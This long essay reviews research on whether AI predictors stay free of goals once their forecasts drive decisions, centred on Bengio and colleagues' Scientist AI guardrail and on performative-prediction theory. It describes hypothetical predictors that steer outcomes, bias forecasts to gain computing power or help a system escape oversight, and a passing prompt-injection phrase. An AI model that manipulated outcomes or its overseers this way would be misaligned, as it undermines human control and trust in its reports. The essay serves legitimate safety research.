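# Whether a Predictor Stays Non-Agentic Once Its Outputs Decide What Gets Built

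## What a predictor is, and how its outputs can decide what gets built

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability. Asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it only outputs a number between 0 and 1. In AI safety research, the term is used in a proposal to build very capable AI solely as a predictor, so that people can use its knowledge without having to trust its intentions, because it has none. An older name for such a system is an oracle. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes an oracle AI as one that makes forecasts about the world but does not autonomously pursue goals.

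An agent, by contrast, selects its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, and would select different ones if their effects were different. The philosophy paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference with a match you expect to lose. You might expect this as a predictor would, from evidence about how the match will go, or as an agent would, by deciding to throw it and so settling the result.

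*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical arguments that a capable goal-directed system will tend to seek self-preservation and power, since both are useful for almost any goal. The paper proposes an alternative, the Scientist AI, with a predictor at its core. It defines the predictor as a function that assigns a number Q(y | x), strictly between 0 and 1, to each statement y in a context x, and that keeps no memory between queries. An ordinary program called the scaffold asks the predictor questions and decides what, if anything, to release.

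People want predictions in order to act on them, and there would be little to argue about if nobody did. Suppose an engineering firm has twenty designs for industrial pumps. A predictor estimates the chance that each pump fails seriously within five years, and the firm builds every design with an estimate below 15% and no others. The predictor only produces twenty estimates, but under the firm's rule they determine which pumps get built.

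### How a predictor learns to be accurate

Most modern predictors are neural networks, which are very large formulas with many adjustable numbers. The training procedure, called gradient descent, takes a past case with a known outcome, computes a penalty for the network's forecast, and works out which direction to change each number to lower that penalty. It then shifts all the numbers slightly in those directions and repeats this with more cases. The resulting network depends heavily on the formula for the penalty.

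The usual choice is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

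Suppose we seal a forecast about a pump already in service in an envelope, so that it cannot affect whether the pump fails. The evidence supports a 20% chance of failure. A forecast of p then has an expected penalty of 0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p². An honest forecast of 0.20 gives 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16, while 0.40 gives 0.20 and 0.14 gives 0.1636. For any true chance q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI forecasters this way, also states that honest reporting is the unique minimum, with an expected penalty of q(1 − q).

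Lowering a forecast from an honest 20% to 14%, which would be enough to get a design under the firm's threshold, adds only 0.0036 to the expected penalty. Even an honest forecaster expects some penalty, and it is larger when the event is more uncertain. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through a case in which a forecaster with a belief of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 when reporting it truthfully. With a belief of 0.05, the expected penalty would be below 0.05. Neither fact gives the forecaster a reason to misreport while the forecast stays in its envelope, where it can't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that earlier work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such influence, and forecasts that change outcomes need a separate treatment.

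Scoring rules can be used to fit models as well as to grade finished forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how a statistician can fit a model by choosing the parameters with the lowest average score on the data. Large language models are fitted this way in their basic training, which penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. This penalty is the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule.

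### Four routes from an output to the world

The simplest route is that someone reads the answer and acts on it. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The same could happen at the pump firm without any formal rule. An engineer who sees an estimate of 12% may add a relief valve or skip an inspection.

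A predictor can also act as a gatekeeper, meaning that its estimates determine whether a proposed action or design goes ahead, as with the 15% rule. Bengio and colleagues intend their predictor to serve as a gatekeeper for other AI systems, which they call a guardrail. The scaffold takes the predictor's estimate of how likely a candidate action is to cause a specified harm, and blocks the action if that estimate exceeds the risk of abstaining by more than a threshold. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the same project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives sample questions such as whether executing a piece of source code will pose a security risk. A gatekeeper can only pass or stop what something else has proposed, so it has less power than it would if it wrote the proposals. Its power is still not small, because twenty yes-or-no verdicts can pick out any of 1,048,576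 different sets of designs.

The estimate can also train or rank another system. For example, the firm might get its designs from a design program and adjust that program after each batch so that its next designs get lower failure estimates. The predictor's output is then a training signal, a score used to adjust a system during training. Unlike a veto, a training signal changes the source of the proposals. It moves the program toward whatever the predictor rates as safe, including designs it rates as safe by mistake. Machine learning has long used such arrangements. In the actor-critic method, one component (the critic) estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and another (the actor) learns to follow those estimates.

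Finally, results can become training data for the next predictor. Five years later, the firm knows which of its pumps failed, and it adds those records to the archive it uses to train a successor. The archive then has outcomes for the designs the old predictor let through but none for the designs it stopped, because nobody built them. Bengio and colleagues allow this route only if the consequences of a predictor's released answers never feed back into its own training run. If someone observes those consequences later, they may enter a subsequent run only as ordinary records in a larger dataset.

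A single estimate can have all four effects. The 9% estimate that gets a pump approved for production may also reassure the maintenance crew, serve as a reward for the design program and, after five years, lead to one more record in the archive.

### Two tests of agency

Whether any of this makes a predictor an agent depends on how agency is defined, and the literature offers more than one definition. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They call a system agentic to the extent that it scores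 high on all three, and they argue that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

Their example of goal-directedness is a chess engine, which prefers winning to losing. They argue that a classifier trained with the logarithmic score has no such preference, because its objective follows naturally from making observations. A classifier that puts double weight on one class does have such a preference. If training doubled the penalty in every case where a pump failed, the best-scoring estimate for a true failure chance q would be 2q/(1 + q), so a design with a 10% chance of failing would be estimated at 18% and rejected. The firm may well want that much caution. But it could get the same decisions from honest estimates by lowering its threshold to about 8%, which would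 let anyone see the choice and dispute it.

Affordances are harder to determine, because they depend on the surroundings as much as on the system. A scale wired to a gate can open it, although nothing inside the scale has changed. Similarly, the 15% rule lets the predictor affect what gets built without changing the predictor itself. For the proposal to hold once the predictor is in use, it therefore has to rely mainly on the predictor's lack of goals.

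*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency based on cause and effect instead of components. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares, and cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. It should head right. If the ice were so bad that the mouse slipped more often than not, a mouse that had learned about the ice would head left, because that would be the better way to reach the right square, where the cheese is still likely to be. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

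Systems that do not adapt, but whose makers would have built them differently, are harder to classify. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat works as before, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, they say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions for their results, the frozen system is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They argue that the relevant notion of an agent for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the creation process.

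In a rough version of the test for the pump firm, we would keep each design's real chance of failure fixed and change what the firm does with the estimates, for example by having it build the designs above 15% or ignore the estimates altogether. We would then train the predictor again under the new arrangement. If the estimates change, something in the training responds to how they are used. A network trained only on an archive that predates the rule should give the same estimates either way. This is the intuition behind what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, in which no update or selection depends on what the predictor's outputs cause. It also makes sense to test the finished network by describing the firm's rule in the question. An honest answer should then change only where the rule alters a pump's chance of failing.

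This is narrower than the published test. When applied to the actor-critic method, Kenton and colleagues' procedure classifies the critic as a separate decision-maker whose goal is accurate estimates, even though it only estimates. So a predictor can count as an agent with respect to its score. For safety, the important question is whether that goal extends to the world, so that the effects of the predictor's estimates influence which estimates it gives.

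### The question in its two forms

Asking whether a predictor stays non-agentic can mean asking whether the predictor itself acquires a goal, or whether the whole arrangement of predictor, threshold, engineers and design program behaves as if it had one. Bengio and colleagues state that a system may be agentic as a whole even if the predictor inside it is not. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, draws a related distinction between explicit and implicit agency. Explicit agency is engineered and visible, as when a program wraps a model in a loop that keeps prompting it to act until the task is done. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

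Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. Kenton and colleagues accept that their classifications depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their actor-critic example, a plausible diagram that treats the actor as mere machinery wrongly implies, in their view, that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings. A coarser diagram that merges actor and critic shows a single agent that is trying to do so.

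Four positions have grown up around these questions.

- Bengio and colleagues hold that the right training can keep a predictor free of goals, even one that accurately forecasts the effects of its own answers.
- Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast can influence its outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is in general not an honest one, so that scoring on outcomes rewards influence.
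- According to *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a sufficiently general predictor may start to plan toward outcomes even if its training data are fixed and nobody acts on its outputs during training.
- A commenter in the discussion of oracles that accompanies the essay puts the agency in the combination: if operators list possible actions, ask the oracle how each would score on some measure and carry out the best, then oracle and operators together maximise expected utility.

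Only some of these positions contradict one another. The LessWrong essay contradicts Bengio and colleagues' claim about the predictor itself. Oesterheld and colleagues' result concerns forecasters that maximise their score on events they can affect, and Bengio and colleagues design their training to avoid producing such a forecaster. The commenter's recipe is close to what the pump firm already does, and it would work just as well with a predictor that had no goals.

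## The case that training can keep a predictor free of goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues trace unwanted goals in current AI systems to how developers train them. Language models first learn to imitate text written by people, who write in pursuit of goals, so the models may acquire those goals too. Developers then reward the models for answers that evaluators like, which favours answers for their effect on the reader. The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid both sources of goals. Bengio, who leads the work, told 80,000 Hours that making a system honest only requires changing the training objective and how the data is processed.

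According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a network has no goals when training starts, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, and random initial parameters are very unlikely to produce them. The network that training aims for, an ideal estimate of what the data imply, has no goals either. The difficulty is keeping the network from acquiring goals during training.

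### Recording who said what

Suppose the pump firm's archive contains a brochure in which a manufacturer calls a new seal reliable. A language model trained on the brochure learns to write similar text. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a record stating that this manufacturer, in this brochure and on this date, called the seal reliable, which is true even if the seal leaks. Bengio and colleagues call the conversion of ordinary text into such records contextualization. Only direct measurements, the results of executed programs and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record that somebody said something. Bengio's 2025 talk on an earlier version of the argument, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

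The predictor then has to work out whether the seal is reliable. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain each record. Whenever a record reports a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. The predictor gives each statement a probability, which should depend on who made the claim. Say half of all new seals are reliable. If manufacturers praise 95% of their reliable seals and 80% of their unreliable ones, the brochure raises the probability only from 50% to 54%. If a testing laboratory passes 90% of reliable seals and 20% of unreliable ones, a pass raises it from 50% to 82%.

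Fornasiere and colleagues expect facts to be the best explanation of what people say. A single fact about the seal can explain the brochure, the laboratory report and a pile of warranty claims, whereas a model without that fact would have to explain each one separately. They give the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A model trained on it in the usual way would come to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who make it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the same reasoning to text that tells an AI to ignore its previous instructions. The predictor would treat this as the fact that someone wrote those words, and it has not been trained to follow orders.

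The paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. A statement such as "the seal is reliable" may also not keep its ordinary meaning inside the network, since training can rarely check such statements directly. The network might come to use it to mean something similar, such as "most engineers would call the seal reliable". When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this kind of change in meaning. He had arguments against expecting it but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that would compare the network's use of such statements with their normal meaning.

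### A target that does not depend on use

The completed dataset stays fixed throughout training. Together with a starting set of beliefs, it determines a probability for every question, and these probabilities make up the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues require the training penalty to be zero if the predictor matches the posterior everywhere and positive otherwise, but they don't commit to a particular formula. The 54% for the seal is an example of a posterior probability. It follows from the 50%, the 95% and the 80%, and it would be the same whether the firm planned to buy the seal, ban it or ignore the answer.

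They call a predictor honest if its answers follow the posterior in this way. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has little data or poor starting beliefs. A real network can also only approximate the posterior, because calculating it exactly is infeasible. This kind of honesty involves no concern for anyone's welfare. LawZero points out that the predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but would not care about the principle.

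### Treating released answers as interventions

A released answer can change the world, so a predictor with a good model of the world must be able to forecast its own effects. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating released answers as interventions, a concept from the study of causation. Learning that a well-informed predictor has given a pump a 12% chance of failure ordinarily tells you something about the pump, because the predictor had evidence for its estimate. But if you suppose that the scaffold releases the number 12% regardless of the evidence, you learn nothing new about the pump's construction, though you can still work out what the engineers would do next. Supposing that the scaffold releases a particular number can therefore change the predictor's estimates about the future but never those about the past.

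In the resulting training questions, as Fornasiere and colleagues describe them, the predictor only has to estimate how likely an event would be if it answered q, for various values of q. For one pump, it might estimate a 9% chance of failure if 12% is released, because an engineer would add a relief valve, and an 11% chance if 5% is released, because an inspector would skip a visit. Training corrects these estimates for accuracy and does not choose among them. It also blocks corrections from passing back through the released number, so forecasting a bad outcome from releasing 12% cannot push the predictor toward a different answer. The scaffold chooses which number to release, using rules that people can read and audit.

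This way, a predictor could forecast its own influence without seeking any. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these hypothetical questions accurately remains an open problem. Before the first release, there are no data on how people react to this particular predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the dataset toy cases in which released predictions affect outcomes. They also require the predictor to assume that the future works by the same mechanisms as the past, so it could, for example, learn from how engineers have reacted to human consultants' estimates.

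*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post criticizing the 2025 version of the proposal, argues that nobody can deduce the correct causal model from data without either making causal assumptions or taking actions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they use causal language. This reply seems strong for valves and seals, which engineers have written about at length, and weaker for people's reactions to a new kind of machine. Errors about such reactions would not give the predictor a goal, but they would make it a worse gatekeeper, because gatekeeping requires comparing the chance of harm if an answer is released with the chance if it is withheld.

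### Keeping consequences out of training

The central rule is consequence-invariance: training must not reward or select a predictor for what its answers bring about. It is easy to break this rule by accident. Suppose the firm trains five predictors, uses each in a different factory for a year, and keeps the one with the best Brier score. This looks like good practice. But if that predictor scored well because people reacted to its estimates in ways that made them come true, the firm has selected a predictor for its influence. Under the rule, the firm has to choose using only the data it had at the start. (It may add the year's results to the dataset for a later run, which raises questions of its own.)

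The rule covers expected consequences as well as observed ones. In his 2025 talk, Bengio describes a system that could lower its future errors by making biased predictions that lead engineers to give it more computing power. A training objective that rewarded expected future accuracy would favour such predictions even if the system never interacted with the world during training. The 2026 paper sketches a way to prevent this by splitting the objective. One part learns explanations from past data, and the other uses them to forecast the future. Errors in the forecasts cannot change the explanations. The paper does not yet analyse whether this is enough to satisfy the formal version of the rule.

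The formal version uses symmetry. Imagine that two suppliers are equally likely to win next year's contract and that nothing in the past favours either. Now swap the suppliers' names in every possible future. The past stays the same, and each future turns into another that was just as likely. The paper considers every rearrangement σ of the possible worlds that keeps the past fixed and preserves all the starting probabilities. It writes σQ for the predictor Q with its questions relabelled accordingly. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

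chance of an update from Q to Q′ = chance of an update from σQ to σQ′.

So relabelling equally likely futures must make no difference to how training proceeds.

The Bayesian posterior has this symmetry because it depends only on the starting probabilities and the past data, and σ changes neither. Rewards for particular outcomes break the symmetry. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but training favours one of them because its answers help supplier A win. After the swap, its relabelled version helps supplier B, so training that still rewards wins by supplier A would no longer favour it. Relabelling has then changed how training proceeds, so the training does not meet the definition.

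Suppliers are easy to swap because each has a name. Many events have no counterpart that can be named. If a pump has a 12% chance of failing, a relabelling can only exchange its failure for another event with a 12% chance, and there may be no way to describe that event in words. In that case, the symmetry doesn't limit the predictor's output about the pump. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many describable counterparts an event has, which they call a critical caveat and leave for later analysis. They also say that the formal property is difficult to certify by testing a system from the outside, and that its exact relationship to the informal rule needs more study.

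### A random walk that follows its forecast

In the paper's main example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right, and if the forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker steps right with exactly that probability. (The printed formula has an inequality reversed, but the accompanying text is consistent only with this reading.) Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the marker without making a mistake.

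Suppose the predictor steers toward 5. It forecasts 3/4 when the marker is below 5, 1/2 when it is at 5, and 1/4 when it is above, and every forecast is perfectly calibrated. Starting from 0, the marker moves up half a step per turn on average and reaches 5 in about ten turns. In the long run, it is exactly at 5 a third of the time and within one step of 5 about 78% of the time.

Exchanging left and right relabels each future as its mirror image. The example assumes that the starting beliefs assign equal probability to all possible forecasts, so each future is as likely as its mirror image. An invariant predictor that forecasts 3/4 when the marker is at 3 must then forecast 1/4 at −3, and it must forecast 1/2 at 0. The rule that steers toward 5 breaks this symmetry because it forecasts 3/4 at all three positions. No invariant predictor can drive the marker toward 5 from every position.

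An invariant predictor can still steer the marker toward 0, however. A rule that forecasts 1/4 when the marker is to the right of 0 and 3/4 when it is to the left is its own mirror image, and it holds the marker at 0 as firmly as the other rule held it at 5. The paper states this limit. An invariant predictor can also pull the marker toward 5 from anywhere on the right and toward −5 from anywhere on the left. It can't favour either target, but once chance has taken the marker to one side, the predictor can keep it near that side's target for a long time.

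In a second version of the example, the positions form a ring, and a random offset after deployment sets the starting point. This makes all positions interchangeable, so an invariant predictor cannot drive the marker toward any of them. Few real goals are likely to be ruled out this completely. Neither "the predictor stays in use" nor "the factory stays open" has an obvious mirror image that can be described in words and is exactly as likely given the past. In this respect, such goals are more like the target at 0 than the target at 5.

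The result also depends on the starting beliefs. If they assigned probability 1 to the scaffold releasing one particular set of steering forecasts, those forecasts would be the honest posterior and would count as invariant. With the even-handed beliefs in the example, the honest forecast is 1/2 everywhere, which does not steer. But a real training run only approaches the honest forecast, and the authors expect individual networks to make lopsided errors along the way, so they require invariance of the training process. If the random starting networks are also even-handed, the symmetry implies that training is no more likely to produce a network that steers toward 5 than one that steers toward −5. It does not imply that either is unlikely, so the authors need a separate argument for that.

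### The safety bound

That argument concerns how rare dangerous predictors are. The paper starts with a particular harm H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own gatekeeper would raise the log-odds of H (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that H happens to the chance that it doesn't) by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. These probabilities come from the honest posterior. The paper then sorts all possible predictors into bands by training penalty, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior.

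The bound has two factors. R_shell describes networks before training. In each band, some fraction of the randomly initialised networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad describes what training does. It is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous fraction of any band can become during training. The theorem states that at every step of training,

chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

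The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction during training is at most C_bad times the original fraction, which is at most R_shell. The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad times R_shell. If one untrained network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. But if training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative. So the theorem is reassuring only if the product of C_bad and R_shell is small.

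The authors expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. An appendix models this geometrically, with a predictor's errors pointing in a random direction in a high-dimensional space where only a small fraction of the dimensions matter for the harm. If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter, an average of 1% of the squared error falls in them. By the appendix's formula, the chance that 2% or more falls there is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. The authors note that this argument can fail if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary a lot with little effect on the training penalty.

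Bengio and colleagues base their case for a small C_bad on consequence-invariance. If training gets no signal about consequences, nothing directly pushes it toward the dangerous predictors, and it could only favour them through an accidental correlation with something it does respond to, such as coherence or fit to the data. They need some argument of this kind because the rarity of dangerous predictors is, on its own, little evidence that training will avoid them. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay on the risk of scheming AI, makes a related objection to counting arguments, which infer that training will probably produce schemers because there are many ways a system could be one. The essay holds that these arguments provide almost no evidence. Bengio and colleagues count in the opposite direction, but a similar objection applies to them, since the number of possible networks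 of some kind is little evidence of which networks training finds. The paper uses C_bad to account for this, but its argument that C_bad is small is informal.

Neither factor can be computed at present. Measuring R_shell directly would require drawing random networks until some happened to predict as well as a trained one, which would never happen in practice. It would also require recognising the dangerous ones, which means calculating their effects under a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. Measuring C_bad has the same problem and would also require many complete training runs. The authors propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands and checking whether quantities that training responds to, such as gradients, can predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would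 not prove it.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result drops both factors but doesn't cover the predictors that arise during training. It also assumes that an honest gatekeeper is safe over the whole period of use, which doesn't follow from a limit on each answer. Suppose a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases add up. The odds then grow by a factor of about 22,000, which would take a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. The paper says that the gatekeeper's safety over the whole period must be checked or assumed for each deployment.

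### Ten thousand errors at once

The paper illustrates how small R_shell might be with a predictor that acts as the gatekeeper for a mental-health chatbot. To cause serious psychological damage to 100 initially healthy users, the gatekeeper would have to pass 100 harmful responses for each of them. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio's 2025 talk has a smaller example based on the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, random play has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning.

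The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent, but a neural network's errors rarely are, because the same weights produce all its answers. Suppose one predictor in a million has learned to treat long, affectionate conversations as safe. If this flaw produces all 10,000 errors, the dangerous fraction is at least one in a million. That is 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁴ times the paper's figure, and the bound would become useless if training made the flaw only a million times more common.

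The paper says that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. It defines R_shell as the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, however those errors arise. The objection therefore does not refute the theorem, but 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is not an estimate of any quantity in it. The paper's other reasons for expecting a small fraction are that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different band, and that training would penalise a distorted idea of harm for conflicting with paraphrases and logical consequences of the same statements. These reasons have some force against a flaw like the one about affectionate conversations, but nobody yet knows how much.

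A simpler flaw may be a bigger problem. The gatekeeper only compares the estimates of harm with and without a response, so if a predictor ignored the response, the two estimates would be the same and the gatekeeper would pass everything, including anything a harmful chatbot produced. This failure requires only one defect and no coordination. Thorough training should remove the defect, since the paper requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. But R_shell is the largest fraction in any band, including bands of barely trained networks, where the defect could be common. The refined bound in the appendix treats each band separately, so it could exclude those early bands, but it then needs an estimate for every band in which a finished predictor might end up.

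### What the authors leave out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It addresses the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude several others:

- People may misuse an honest predictor by deliberately deploying it in harmful ways.
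- An honest predictor may make mistakes because it has too little data or computing power. The bound measures safety against the posterior, so if nothing in the archive suggests that a new alloy corrodes, the gatekeeper may pass pumps made from it.
- Several predictors may interact, for example if the pump firm and its insurer each use one and each reacts to the other's estimates. The bound covers only a single predictor.
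- Developers may build an agent around the predictor, and the paper leaves the safety of such agentic scaffolds to future work.

The authors also do not cover attacks by users who craft misleading questions, or cases where someone engineers the dataset or the starting beliefs so that honest answers lead to harm. They only partly address knowledge that a network has but never puts into words. If a hidden process inside the network used such knowledge to steer safety-critical answers, they would count the result as another pattern of coordinated errors and rely on the bound to make it improbable.

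### Tests so far

The paper proposes experiments but reports none. LawZero's research page, which is incomplete since it omits the safety paper, lists one experimental study. That study predates the safety paper and does not test the predictor. Researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching parts of it off or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to tell that it is being trained.

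Larger tests may follow. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components of the Scientist AI at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero has about 40 staff and that its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

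The argument from a random, goal-free start would not apply to a guardrail built from an existing language model, because that model would begin with whatever it had learned from imitating people. Bengio and colleagues specify that their predictor does not start from such a model. They add that experiments that train one further on contextualized data could still provide evidence about the approach's relative safety and accuracy.

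## The case that scoring forecasts on outcomes rewards influencing them

A forecast can bring about the event it predicts. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a sound bank fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads officials to order social distancing, which prevents many of the infections.

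Two papers showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. They were replying to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who had argued in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount his argument in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023).

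For a single yes-or-no event, the proof that a self-consistent forecast exists is short. Let f(p) be the chance of the event after people have reacted to a published forecast p. Since f(p) is between 0 and 1, the difference f(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. That forecast equals the chance it produces, so it is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to several quantities at once.

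*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that finding this forecast requires knowing how people will react, including how much they will believe it. So a correct forecast may exist that no one can find. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports another objection, that social reactions are rarely continuous, so the theorem rarely applies. This seems too strong for large crowds. Each depositor either withdraws or doesn't, but different depositors panic at different forecasts, so total withdrawals may change smoothly as the forecast changes.

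The objection is more serious when one organisation applies one cutoff. Suppose the pump firm fits a relief valve to every pump whose forecast chance of failure is 15% or more, and one design has a 25% chance of failing without the valve and a 5% chance with it. Any forecast below 15% leaves the chance at 25%, and any other forecast lowers it to 5%, so no forecast is correct. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a real example from Wisconsin public schools, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff for extra help.

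### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* applies the problem to AI. Its characters consider whether a machine that answers questions about the future, and learns by something like gradient descent, will come to make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer argues that the machine's answer isn't separate from the event it expects, so the probability of the event given the answer would be like the probability of an event given itself, which is always 1. A mathematician suggests that a learning algorithm might not settle on a self-fulfilling forecast and could cycle instead.

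John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, disputes the engineer's reasoning, arguing that the machine cannot use its answer as evidence while it is still working that answer out. Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who thinks a share will stay overvalued, but realises that saying so in a column would make investors sell. The analyst can look for a column that would still be true after publication, but that search is an extra step that ordinary prediction does not include.

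In the comments, Lukas Finnveden traced the disagreement to two kinds of training. If the machine learns from a fixed set of past cases, its forecasts cannot affect the outcomes it learns from, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably not seek out self-fulfilling forecasts. But if it makes forecasts about the real world and is rewarded when they come true, training favours forecasts that come true because the machine made them. Developers might train a machine in the second way while believing they were using the first. Maxwell accepted the distinction and said the post was about the first kind.

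Demski's comments list several possible failures, which depend on different kinds of training. In the mildest, the machine drifts into self-fulfilling forecasts without any reward for influence. Demski imagines someone who often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. Each answer makes the person's behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next answer reinforces it. This only requires outcomes to be fed back as training data.

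Other items on the list do need a learner rewarded for outcomes. The machine might choose a forecast because publishing it makes the event easier to predict. Training would favour this only if it compared forecasts by the results each one led to. The machine might also give a forecast that scores worse on today's question in order to get better scores later, which would require a reward that covers several questions together.

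### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

A prediction is called performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines two senses in which such a forecast can be the best available. Let L(p, q) be the expected penalty for forecasting p when the true chance is q.

- A forecast p is stable if L(p, f(p)) ≤ L(r, f(p)) for every alternative r. No other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that p led to.
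- A forecast p is optimal if L(p, f(p)) ≤ L(r, f(r)) for every alternative r. No other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that it would itself have led to.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-consistent ones. The optimal forecast is the one that maximises the score. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

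Suppose the firm spends less on maintaining pumps that it expects to fail. A pump has a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is 0% and a 60% chance if it is 100%. For a forecast p, the chance of failure is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The expected Brier penalty is f(1 − f) for uncertainty plus (p − f)² for misreporting, which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p².

| Published forecast | Chance of failure that results | Penalty from uncertainty | Penalty from misreporting | Total penalty |
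|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.202 | 0.006 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.400 |

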